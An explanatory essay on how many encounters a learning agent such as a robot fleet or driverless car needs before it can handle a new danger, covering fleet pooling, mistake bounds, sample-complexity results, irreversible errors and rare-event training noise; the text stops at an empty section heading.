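# Learning to handle a new danger from repeated encounters: how many are needed, and how to act until then

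## What counts as an encounter, and how long the interim period lasts

An AI system that acts in the world, such as a driverless car or a warehouse robot, will sooner or later meet a situation unlike those in its training. If the system keeps learning while in use, it may come to handle that situation well, but seldom at the first attempt. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) wrote in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* that existing methods need "a significant amount of time and repeated encounters" with an unfamiliar event before the system learns the best way to deal with it. When the event is dangerous, this leaves open how the system should act in the meantime.

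A car that has learned to drive through a city without obstacles has not learned to brake or steer away when it sees a vending machine in its lane. It would need many encounters with the machine to learn the best response, might hit it in some of them, and might have to start again with a motorcycle. Maguire and colleagues did not measure how many encounters this would take. Their experiments tested an emergency response for the first encounter, which is discussed later with other stopgaps, and they relied on earlier work for the claim that learning is slow. That claim is plausible, but it does not specify the number of encounters, which anyone deciding whether a fleet can safely learn on the job needs to know.

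### Agents, policies and learning in use

Researchers call a system of this sort an *agent*. It observes its surroundings and chooses actions. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that its designers define so that higher totals mean better behaviour. A car might gain a little for each metre of progress and lose a lot for a collision. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a policy from the rewards and penalties it receives while acting. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected total reward. In the simplest case, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the total after step t as R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T), where T is the last step. A *near-optimal* policy has an expected total reward within a stated margin of the highest.

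*Online learning* means learning from each observation as it arrives, with performance counted from the start. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes it as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner makes a choice and incurs a loss. Its *regret* is the sum of those losses, including those from early mistakes, minus the total loss it would have incurred if it had made the best single choice in hindsight every round.

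In *continual learning*, an agent keeps learning as conditions change and should retain what it learned before. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for problems in which the best agents never stop learning, whereas an agent is usually expected to find an optimal policy and can then stop. Continual learners can fail through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills when it trains on new data, or through loss of plasticity, in which an agent gradually becomes less able to learn anything new.

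Many deployed systems run neither risk because they do not learn while in service. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, noted that developers of deep-learning systems mostly treat deployment as test time and prevent the model from adapting. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, still describe training followed by deployment with fixed parameters as common practice. The developer then carries out the learning between releases.

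### Time steps, episodes, encounters and training updates

A *novel event* is a situation that the agent's policy is unprepared for, and an *encounter* is one separate occurrence of it. Researchers usually report time steps, episodes or training updates rather than encounters, and converting from one unit to another can change a figure by orders of magnitude.

A *time step* is one round of observing and acting, and has no fixed length in real time. In the simulated car of Maguire and colleagues, it was one frame at 20 frames a second. An emergency response ran for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, all within a single encounter. So when they write that their method needs on the order of 30 data points, they mean 30 steps in front of one obstacle. Most steps contain no danger. A robot that acts 20 times a second and meets a hazard once in 1,000 hours takes 72 million steps between encounters.

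An *episode* is a stretch of activity that ends and then restarts from a standard situation, as a game does. *NovGrid* (2022) uses a small grid world to test how agents cope with change, and in one of its experiments episodes and encounters nearly coincide. An agent learned to open a door with one key, and the experimenters then changed the lock to require a different key. The first stage took 500,000 time steps over just under 2,000 episodes, or about 250 steps each. After the change, the agent needed about 300,000 more steps to settle. That is about 1,200 attempts at the door if episodes stayed the same length, and fewer if they became longer.

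The lock stayed changed, so the agent met the problem every time it played. If a hazard comes and goes, the same number of attempts would take far longer. The street also doesn't reset after a collision. Meinert and colleagues ask for tests in one uninterrupted lifetime partly because a reset can undo the consequences of an agent's earlier actions or rescue it from a bad position.

A *training update* is one adjustment of the network's parameters. It takes computation but doesn't expose anyone to danger. Many agents store past experience and train on it repeatedly. The classic deep Q-network, known for learning Atari games, makes one update every four steps, according to *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), whereas *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that top-performing agents commonly make four or more updates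 per step. A hundred encounters of 30 steps each would yield 750 updates at one update every four steps and 12,000 at four updates per step. The extra updates can help the agent learn more from each encounter, but they also encourage overfitting and loss of plasticity, according to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025). Some measures don't fix the unit of time. *NovelGym* (2024), another test environment, allows time to be given in time steps, actions or processor time.

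To count encounters, someone must first decide which occurrences are of the same event. The nine test scenes of Maguire and colleagues contain four cars in different colours, a motorcycle, a rubbish container, a vending machine, a cash machine and a street sign. An agent that generalises across all of them has met one event nine times, while an agent that must learn each kind of object separately has met six events, five of them only once, and needs enough encounters with each.

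### The length of the interim period

The *interim period* runs from the first encounter until a policy that handles the event is in use. Suppose that N agents share what they learn, that each meets the event at rate r, and that learning it takes K encounters. Together the agents meet it Nr times an hour, so they collect K encounters in K/(Nr) hours. Retraining the policy and releasing it takes a further delay, D. The interim period therefore lasts

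K/(Nr) + D.

The agents keep working throughout. Multiplying this length by the rate Nr gives the number of encounters within the interim period:

K + NrD.

The *interim policy* is whatever governs how the agents act towards the event during the interim period. If each encounter under this policy has probability p of causing harm, the expected number of harmful encounters is p(K + NrD).

All numbers in this running example are invented. A company operates 1,000 robots around the clock, and each robot meets a certain hazard once per 1,000 hours, so the fleet meets it once an hour. Learning to handle the hazard takes 100 encounters. The table compares several arrangements, with a 5% and a 1% chance of harm per encounter.

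| Arrangement | Interim period | Encounters | Harmful at 5% | Harmful at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot alone, no delay | 100,000 hours (11.4 years) | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 robots, each learning alone, no delay | about 100,000 hours | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 robots pooling experience, no delay | 100 hours | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 robots pooling experience, 14-day delay | 436 hours | 436 | about 22 | about 4 |
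| 10,000 robots pooling experience, 14-day delay | 346 hours | 3,460 | 173 | about 35 |

Pooling shortens the wait from years to days. However, a larger pooled fleet still needs K encounters to learn, and it meets the hazard more often during the delay. A delay of 14 days (336 hours) adds 336 encounters for 1,000 robots and 3,360 for 10,000. The delay adds more encounters than the learning itself when Nr exceeds K/D, which here happens at about 300 robots. Above that size, the company gains more from releasing faster than from needing fewer encounters to learn. With 1,000 robots, halving D prevents 168 encounters, while halving K prevents 50.

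A low chance of harm per encounter can still make harm likely over many encounters. If each encounter has a 1% chance of harm and the encounters are independent, the probability of getting through 436 of them without harm is only slightly more than 1%. To expect fewer than one harmful encounter, the company would need an interim policy that fails less than once in 436 encounters.

These figures are averages, and they assume that r and p stay constant. If encounters arrive independently, the 100 hours of collection will typically vary by about 10 hours either way. But encounters can cluster, as when the first snow reaches every robot in a city on the same morning. Partial improvements released during the period would also lower p.

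An evaluation that tests only the finished policy leaves out all the harm done before the policy was finished. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) proposes judging continual learners by their average error over their whole lifetime, which includes the "transient error" of learning a new task from scratch. For a single dangerous event, p(K + NrD) is a rough version of that error, counted in harmful encounters.

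### How well fleets pool experience, and how fast they release it

Using the product Nr assumes that every robot's encounter is equally useful for learning. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, describe the ideal case in simulation, where N identical agents in N copies of an environment gather data N times as fast as one agent. They also try to reduce redundancy between the agents by making them behave differently. Encounters in a fleet can be redundant too. Fifty robots that cross the same oil patch on the same floor learn far less than they would from fifty different encounters, although each robot still risks an accident.

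Evidence from physical robots largely supports pooling. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots shared their attempts at manual tasks to improve one common policy, and each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size. On packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the policy began at 79.2% success. It reached 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96, over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. With only eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it had started on this task and on assembling a stool, possibly because they had not produced enough varied successes to learn from. Giving the number of encounters needed as a single number K leaves out the possibility that a small amount of experience makes performance worse.

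These tasks also gave the learner two advantages that a robot lacks when it meets a danger only once in 1,000 hours. The starting policy failed at phone packing about one time in five, so useful failures were plentiful, and operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

The delay D depends on how the developer works. Traditionally, the developer collects data, retrains the policy away from the field and then deploys it. Balloch observed that by the time a developer has data from the changed environment, the system must already have been acting suboptimally in it, which can be dangerous. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, removed much of this delay by updating a shared policy while 16 robots kept working at eight tasks. Average success reached 95%, typically after only a few hours of real-world interaction. If the company in the running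 example could cut its delay to three hours, the delay would add three encounters instead of 336.

Releasing new policies more often does not always improve learning. The phone-packing system reached 86.7% success when its 16 robots received a new policy every 500 training updates, compared with 80.0% for every 1,500 updates and 75.0% for every 100. For a dangerous machine, D also includes the time spent checking that the new policy works. A developer can let a tea-making robot try an unchecked policy, but a driverless car's policy needs checking first, as the later discussion of Waymo's cars and stopped school buses shows.

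### Why "optimal" is often stricter than necessary

The 2021 claim is about the optimal policy, which safety rarely requires. The best response to a vending machine in the road may be to slow slightly and steer around it, losing a second. Stopping in front of it earns less reward but still avoids the collision. K therefore depends on the standard used, and learning to hit the obstacle only seldom may take far fewer encounters than learning to respond as well as possible.

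Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, show that finding a good enough action can take far fewer tries than finding the best one. Their agent chooses among M actions, each with a fixed reward that a single try reveals. Each reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After t tries, the chance that the agent has found the best action is at most t/M. Finding an action whose reward is within ε of the maximum takes about 1/ε tries on average, however many actions there are, because each new action has a probability ε of being good enough. With 10,000 actions and an ε of 0.05, this takes about 20 tries, after which the chance of having found the best action is at most 0.2%.

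The example applies only partly to dangers. In it, the agent loses only some reward by trying an action, whereas a bad try in front of an obstacle may wreck the car. A small margin in reward also does not guarantee a small risk. If a hazard appears once in 1,000 hours, a policy that drives straight into it can still come close to the best average reward, unless the penalty for a collision is enormous. The standard for a dangerous event should apply to each encounter, for instance a chance of harm below one in a thousand.

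Another reason not to wait for the optimum is that in the problems Abel and colleagues define, the best agents never stop learning, so an interim period that lasted until learning was complete would have no end.

A lower standard shortens the interim period by a larger proportion when the delay is short. Suppose the robots in the running example learn to stop safely after 20 encounters but need 100 to learn to handle the hazard optimally. With a 14-day delay, requiring only that they stop safely reduces the interim period from 436 encounters to 356, or by less than a fifth. With a three-hour delay, it reduces the period from 103 encounters to 23.

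## Calculating the fewest encounters that could suffice

In the running example, we assumed that learning takes 100 encounters. For simple problems, we can calculate the number instead. It ranges from one to millions, depending mainly on whether an action always has the same result, how many possibilities the agent has to tell apart, and whether the agent survives its mistakes.

### When an action always has the same result

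Suppose a car facing a vending machine has five options: carry on, swerve left, swerve right, brake or sound its horn. Three of them always end in a collision and two never do. If the car can detect each result and link it to the action that caused it, every collision rules out one bad action, so the car collides at most three times. A car that tries the actions in random order, without repeating any, collides once on average before it finds a good one. With b bad actions and g good ones, the average number of collisions is b/(g + 1).

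The car may need far more encounters if it doesn't learn which action caused a collision. Even two options at each of the 30 steps of an emergency response give 2³⁰ possible sequences, or about a billion. If only one sequence avoids the collision, and the car learns only that a whole sequence failed, it may have to rule them out one at a time.

Most agents also meet more than one kind of object, so they need a rule to tell dangerous objects from harmless ones. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) analysed a learner that sees a list of yes-or-no features, predicts yes or no, and then finds out whether it was right. The correct answer always follows one rule from a known, finite set. Suppose each obstacle is described by ten features, such as whether it is large, metallic or moving, and is dangerous if it has at least one feature from some unknown subset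 of the ten. Ten features have 2¹⁰ subsets, so there are 1,024 possible rules.

A naive learner picks any rule that fits everything so far and keeps it until it fails. Each mistake may eliminate only that one rule, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules can make up to 1,023 mistakes (Sutherland and Hu, *Online Learning*, 2025). The *halving algorithm* instead predicts whatever the majority of the remaining rules predict. Each mistake shows that at least half of the remaining rules are wrong, and the algorithm discards them. Ten mistakes are therefore enough to reduce 1,024 rules to one, which must be the true rule. In general, the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the number of rules.

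Sometimes it makes far fewer mistakes. Littlestone gives the example of a set in which each rule marks a different single object as dangerous. The majority votes "harmless" every time until the learner runs into the dangerous object and then knows the rule. That collision is the only mistake it can make, however many rules there are.

Mistake bounds count collisions and needless stops equally. A more careful learner could stop whenever any remaining rule predicts danger. It never collides as long as the true rule is in the set, but each needless stop might eliminate only one rule, so it could make up to 1,023 of them. For the ten-feature rules, it makes at most ten, because each needless stop clears all of the obstacle's features, including at least one that was still under suspicion.

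This works only if the learner finds out, after stopping, that the obstacle was harmless. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume instead that an agent that holds back learns nothing about what would have happened otherwise. Their assumption is probably more realistic for driving, since a car that stops for a cardboard box doesn't find out that it could have driven over it.

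Littlestone's bound limits the number of mistakes, and therefore the harm done during the interim period, but not how long that period lasts. It holds for any order of examples, including one chosen by an adversary, so the same familiar object could turn up thousands of times before the first informative one. The ten mistakes might all come in a week or be spread over ten years.

The best possible mistake bound has an exact formula, but according to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023), it applies only when feedback contains no errors, the true rule is in the set and the learner does not randomise. With the halving algorithm, one faulty sensor reading can permanently eliminate the true rule.

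If the set of possible rules is infinite, there may be no bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose that objects are dangerous above some weight, which could be any number between 0 and 1,000 kg. Sutherland and Hu show that an adversary can make the learner wrong every time by repeatedly presenting an object from the middle of the range still in doubt. The number of mistakes is bounded if we ignore those on objects close to the true limit. A learner that always guesses the middle of the range still in doubt at least halves that range with each mistake. After ten mistakes the range is less than 1 kg wide, so any further mistakes concern objects within 1 kg of the true limit.

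### When results vary

Braking on a wet floor may work one time and fail the next, so a single bad result no longer rules an action out. The agent has to estimate how often each action fails, and the number of trials it needs depends on the gap, Δ, between the two failure rates.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is always enough. Take n independent results, each scored between 0 and 1. The probability that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same limit holds for falling short by t or more. Now let the agent try each of two actions n times and choose the one with the lower failure rate in its trials. It can choose wrongly only if at least one of the two averages is off by Δ/2 or more in the misleading direction. For each average, the probability of this is at most e^(−nΔ²/2). Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for n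 gives

n = 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ².

With δ = 0.05, this comes to about 24 trials of each action for a gap of 0.5 and about 600 for a gap of 0.1. The number of trials is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many. In *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Brunskill (2015) build the same kind of error margins into a learning algorithm.

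The formula overestimates how many trials are needed. As derived, it limits the chance of error in each average to 5%, which would allow a 10% chance of a wrong choice. But applying the inequality directly to the difference between the averages shows that half as many trials would keep the chance of a wrong choice below 5%. Calculating the probabilities directly, with ties settled by a coin toss, lowers the number further.

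| Failure rates of the two actions | Gap | Trials of each by the formula | Inequality applied to the difference | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 0.5 | 24 | 12 | about 5 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.1 | 600 | 300 | about 135 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.04 | 3,745 | 1,873 | about 100 |

The last row most resembles a real hazard, and there the formula overstates the number almost 40 times. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm also uses a second kind of margin, which is narrower when the variance is small. Even so, 100 trials of each action is a lot for a dangerous event, and they would include six failures on average. An agent can expect fewer failures if it shifts towards the better-looking action as the evidence comes in, instead of dividing its trials equally.

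In the running example, where the fleet meets the hazard once an hour, 24 trials of each of two actions would take two days and 600 of each would take 50 days. Testing more actions would take longer, since each needs its own trials.

### When one decision leads to another

An agent usually has to make a series of decisions, and an early one can determine which options it has later. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved how many episodes such an agent may need. Their result uses five quantities:

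- S is the number of distinct states that the agent can be in.
- A is the number of actions available in each state.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.
- ε is the margin: the agent's final policy must come within ε of the highest expected total reward.
- δ is the probability with which the agent may fail to find such a policy.

Take any algorithm that meets this standard in every environment of this type. There is then at least one environment in which it needs, on average, a number of episodes of the order of

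(H³SA/ε²) ln(1/δ).

The proof uses an environment that resembles a combination lock. In its smallest version, the agent starts in a waiting state and decides at each step whether to stay or leave. Leaving takes it to a second state, where it picks one of A actions. It then lands in either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at each later step once rewards begin, or a bad state, which gives none. The two are equally likely unless the agent takes one particular action at one particular moment, which makes the good state slightly more likely. Waiting doesn't reduce the agent's total reward, because rewards begin only after the last moment for leaving. In larger versions, a branching tree of states lies between the waiting state and the final choice, and the agent must also find the one correct branch.

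The formula comes from multiplying the number of combinations by the number of trials each one needs. There are about H moments to leave, about S branches and A actions, so there are about HSA combinations. Landing in the good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so to come within ε of the best total, the agent must detect a difference in probability of about ε/H. By the reasoning for two actions, that takes about (H/ε)² ln(1/δ) trials per combination. The proof needs a different argument, because Hoeffding's inequality shows only that some number of trials is enough. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues show that with fewer episodes, the environment with the special action would produce data too similar to those from an environment without one.

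In this example, the same action in the same state has different effects at different steps. If the effects are the same at every step, the agent has no special step to find, and H³ becomes H². Dann and Brunskill had already obtained H² with another example, in which the agent lands in one of many states at random and faces a separate choice between actions in each.

Under the formula, doubling the number of actions doubles the number of episodes, and halving the margin quadruples it. Doubling the length of each episode multiplies the number by eight if the margin stays fixed, but only by two if the margin grows in proportion to the length.

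The formula is almost useless as a forecast. With 10 states, 2 actions, 30 steps, a margin of 1 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 1.6 million episodes. The full theorem includes a factor of 1/3,456, which reduces the guaranteed minimum to about 470. That minimum applies to an environment designed to be as hard to learn as possible, where trying one combination reveals nothing about any other. An obstacle in the road is seldom like that, because finding that braking early works better than braking late suggests that braking even earlier is worth trying.

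The formula is also hard to use when there are many states. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. If each form were a separate state, the number of episodes given by the formula would have more than 30 digits. Agents can still learn from camera images because they treat similar images alike.

The dependence on S, A, H and ε is nevertheless real. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an algorithm that needs at most this order of episodes in any such environment, apart from logarithmic factors. They add that algorithms often perform much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest, and they prove stronger guarantees for nearly deterministic environments.

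For a novel event, the episodes to count are the encounters themselves.

### Mistakes, episodes and regret

The results so far count different things. Littlestone counts mistakes, whenever they happen. Reinforcement learning theorists do something similar when they count the episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy by more than ε. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues mainly count all the episodes before the agent stops and outputs a policy, whether they went well or badly. The third measure is regret, which here means the total reward lost compared with the optimal policy.

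An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an agent might make the worst possible mistake in episodes 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and otherwise act perfectly. After a million episodes it has made only seven mistakes and its average regret is close to zero, but it will never stop making them. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an algorithm with the best possible regret can behave this way. In the paper's medical example, such an algorithm could give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients. Regret also does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects.

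A limit on the number of mistakes has a different weakness because it ignores every shortfall smaller than ε. The agent may therefore remain slightly worse than necessary forever, and many algorithms of this kind stop learning once they reach that margin. For a dangerous event, this is often acceptable as long as the margin is a tolerable risk of harm per encounter.

Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee both that expected regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes in every two-action problem and that the number of mistakes stays finite for small margins. To guarantee low regret, the agent must keep trying the action that looks worse, in case its early results were misleading. If that action really is worse, each further try is another mistake. Their own standard, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of mistakes of every size at once but allows a small probability that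 the whole guarantee fails.

The number of episodes before a policy is ready corresponds to K in the running example when a fleet gathers data and then waits for a new release. The number of mistakes is more useful for an agent that updates itself continuously, because its policy may improve long before learning finishes.

### Errors that the agent cannot repair

All these calculations assume that the agent can make a mistake and carry on. But some mistakes are catastrophes that later good behaviour cannot repair. For example, a robot that drives down a stairwell may be too badly damaged to try again.

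*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and nothing indicates which is which. One trial is enough to find out, but by then it is too late to use the answer. No algorithm can do better than guess unless errors are reversible, the agent has prior knowledge, or someone helps it.

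Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent's policy eventually becomes as good as possible from the agent's current situation. This is a weak requirement, which even an agent trapped at the bottom of a stairwell meets, because no policy could do better from there. Yet Cohen and colleagues show that any such agent will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

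The proof relies on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it has tried a risky sequence of actions 50 times, with bad results, and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that would have looked the same so far, but in which the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment must become optimal in that one too, so it cannot stop trying the sequence. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

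How much this matters for a real machine depends on the assumptions. One of them, "No Heaven", is that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. That assumption seems reasonable for a car or a robot, and Cohen and colleagues note that the existing asymptotically optimal agents are doomed even without it.

The demand for success in every computable environment is much less realistic. A delivery robot doesn't need to allow for a world in which its 51st fall down the stairs brings an enormous reward. An agent that weighs such possibilities by their probability can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 thereafter. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date will never come. If it tries the second action at step 100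 and gets nothing, that probability rises to about 99%, and further attempts are no longer worth the lost reward. Such an agent gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality and may miss something good, but this seems a sensible tradeoff for avoiding more falls.

The theorem also concerns an unlimited future, so it gives no estimate of the risk during the first hundred encounters. And "incapacitated" covers some desirable outcomes. A warehouse robot behind a solid barrier can no longer drive down the stairwell, but it can still move boxes. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit a chess program that is unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the open world would lose much of its ability to act if it lost every means of self-destruction.

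Liaw and Plaut study a narrower problem, closer to engineering. Their agent has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each new situation it either follows that policy or abstains, which is always safe and earns nothing. Following the policy can cause a loss of any size. If situations can be sufficiently far from familiar ones, an agent that always follows its policy the first time, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have infinite expected regret. The regret can be infinite because losses are assumed to have no limit, whereas the loss from a wrecked robot is finite, but the result still shows that one careless trial can outweigh everything gained later.

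A cautious agent can learn safely if similar situations have similar results. Suppose that following the policy earns 0.5 in a familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance from it. Then the reward cannot be negative within five units, so the agent can safely gather experience there. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can learn by being cautious about unfamiliar situations, provided that these keep coming from one fixed distribution. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent's only safe choice is to abstain. Their guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, so it is of little use for raw camera images.

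Paul Christiano's post *Low stakes alignment*, which is about making AI systems act as people intend, offers a way to decide which kind of problem one faces. It calls a setting low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". We then care about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant times ρk√T. The limit on the average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, halving when T quadruples.

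The product ρk is the damage that can build up before retraining takes effect. In the running example with 1,000 robots and a 14-day delay, the robots have 336 encounters before a new policy arrives. If the worst result of each is a broken parcel worth £20, the company can lose at most £6,720 and can afford to let the robots learn from their mistakes. If the worst result is a death, ρk is large even when k is 1. The number of encounters needed for learning may be the same in both cases.

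Christiano treats high-stakes settings as a separate problem, "handling catastrophes", and considers it harder to define. Even when each decision has low stakes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. The bound has been proved only for a class of mathematically simple learning problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, partly because the experiments so far are broadly consistent with it.

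### What prior knowledge changes

An agent that already knows something about a new danger has fewer possibilities to rule out. If the car's design data show that swerving at speed always ends in a collision, the car has one bad action left to discover instead of three. For the halving algorithm, each halving of the initial set of rules lowers the maximum number of mistakes by one, so starting with 32 rules instead of 1,024 lowers it from ten to five.

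Knowing which kinds of rule are plausible can lower the limit on mistakes much further. Suppose 1,000 features describe an obstacle. If any subset of them might make it dangerous, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules and the limit is 1,000 mistakes. If at most two features matter, only 500,501 rules remain and the limit drops to 18. Littlestone's main result is a fast algorithm that uses this kind of knowledge and makes a number of mistakes that grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

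When the same action can have different results, knowledge can reduce the number of actions worth comparing, but not the number of trials needed to tell two given actions apart. Reliable data from elsewhere can replace some of those trials. In sequences of decisions, the worst-case number of episodes needed is proportional to the number of states, S, so an agent that can treat 100 kinds of stationary obstacle as one state has about a hundredth as much to learn about them.

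For a catastrophe, the tolerable number of harmful trials is zero, so the agent must get its knowledge of the danger from its designers, a simulator, another machine's accident or a mentor it can ask, rather than from its own mistakes.

All these reductions in the number of encounters depend on the knowledge being right. If a robot considers only rules about an obstacle's shape, but the real danger is the wet floor around it, the true rule is not among those it considers. The limit of ten mistakes then no longer holds, and the robot can keep sliding into obstacles however many encounters it has.

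## Why neural-network agents need more encounters and repeat mistakes

The halving algorithm rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities after every mistake and never brings one back. Neural networks learn less efficiently. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and each training update changes many of them slightly. One encounter with a danger may therefore change the agent's behaviour very little, and later training on other situations can reverse the change.

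### When almost none of the data concern the danger

A training program improves a network by estimating the *gradient*, which is how much a small increase in each parameter would change the average score on the data. In reinforcement learning, the score depends on reward. The program can't average over every possible situation, so it averages the contributions of a batch of samples and moves each parameter a small step in the direction the average indicates.

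Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyse training when only a small share of the samples, ρ, comes from critical moments. They assume that the normal samples' contributions to the gradient average out to zero, so the critical samples alone determine the true gradient. In any actual batch, the normal contributions don't cancel exactly, and the remainder is noise.

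Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the same gradient from n samples. The ordinary estimate averages all n contributions, while the other sets the contribution of every normal sample to zero before averaging. Both are correct on average, but the variance of the ordinary estimate is provably at least 1/ρ times that of the other. If one sample in a million is critical, the ordinary estimate's variance is at least a million times as large.

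To prove this, let X be one sample's contribution to the gradient for one parameter, and μ its mean. The variance of X is E[X²] − μ². Assume that X² is independent of whether the sample is critical, so that normal and critical samples have the same mean squared contribution. Setting the normal contributions to zero then reduces E[X²] to ρE[X²] and leaves μ unchanged. The new variance is ρE[X²] − μ², which is at most ρ(E[X²] − μ²) because ρ is at most 1. Averaging over n samples divides both variances by n, so their ratio stays the same.

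For example, suppose each normal sample pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, each critical sample pushes it up by 1, and one sample in a million is critical. The average push is one millionth. The ordinary estimate's typical error shrinks to that size only after 10¹² samples, about a million of them critical. Setting the normal samples' pushes to zero reduces the number needed to a million, of which one is critical on average.

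The later journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), gives the factor as 10^r, where r = −log₁₀ ρ is the "rarity" of the critical events. It describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but only because r is a logarithm, and the factor is still 1/ρ. In the example above, the noise in the ordinary estimate barely changes as the danger becomes rarer, but the signal shrinks, which has the same effect on learning as a larger variance would.

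Liu and Feng argue that the independence assumption holds roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But once an agent is in service, its network has largely adapted to familiar situations, so these may produce small corrections, while an unexpected collision produces a large one. If each critical sample in the example produced a correction 100 times as large as a normal sample does, the factor would fall from a million to about 100, and so would the number of critical samples that the ordinary estimate needs. The journal version notes that the assumptions need not hold exactly, which is true for the general conclusion, but the factor of a million depends on them. The theorem also describes the noise in a single training step, so it does not predict how many encounters an agent will need in total.

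Even so, ρ can be extremely small. If a robot in the running example acts 20 times a second and each encounter lasts 30 steps, about one step in 2.4 million is critical. According to Liu and Feng, the imbalance in safety-critical perception for driverless cars often exceeds a million to one, whereas the usual methods for imbalanced data work for ratios up to about a thousand to one.

Using only critical samples would remove most of the noise, but someone has to decide which samples are critical. The network needs crashes and also near misses, in which the car met the same danger and avoided a crash. If the data included only the times the car braked late and hit something, they would contain no example of braking early enough. Not every moment before a crash belongs in the critical set. A car may drive normally for a minute before another driver swerves into its path, and the network can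 learn little from that minute about how to respond to the swerve.

Even a perfect selection doesn't remove the need to encounter the danger. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a paper on training language models, considers rewards that are zero unless some rare event occurs. It proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample is then at most the square root of the event's probability. If that probability is one in a million, the ratio is at most 1 in 1,000. Averaging n samples improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so it takes at least about a million samples for the signal to match the noise. In that many samples, the event occurs once on average.

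Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* that conventional algorithms are likely to learn slowly if rare events occur only at their natural rate. Some methods are less affected. In *temporal-difference learning*, the agent updates its prediction for each state using its prediction for the next state, instead of waiting for the final outcome. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that one such method can estimate quantities related to rare events far more efficiently than averaging final outcomes. The result applies to prediction in systems with a finite number of states, so it does not show that a neural network would learn the right response equally efficiently. Developers can also create rare events artificially for training, as discussed later.

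### How an avoided danger fades from the data

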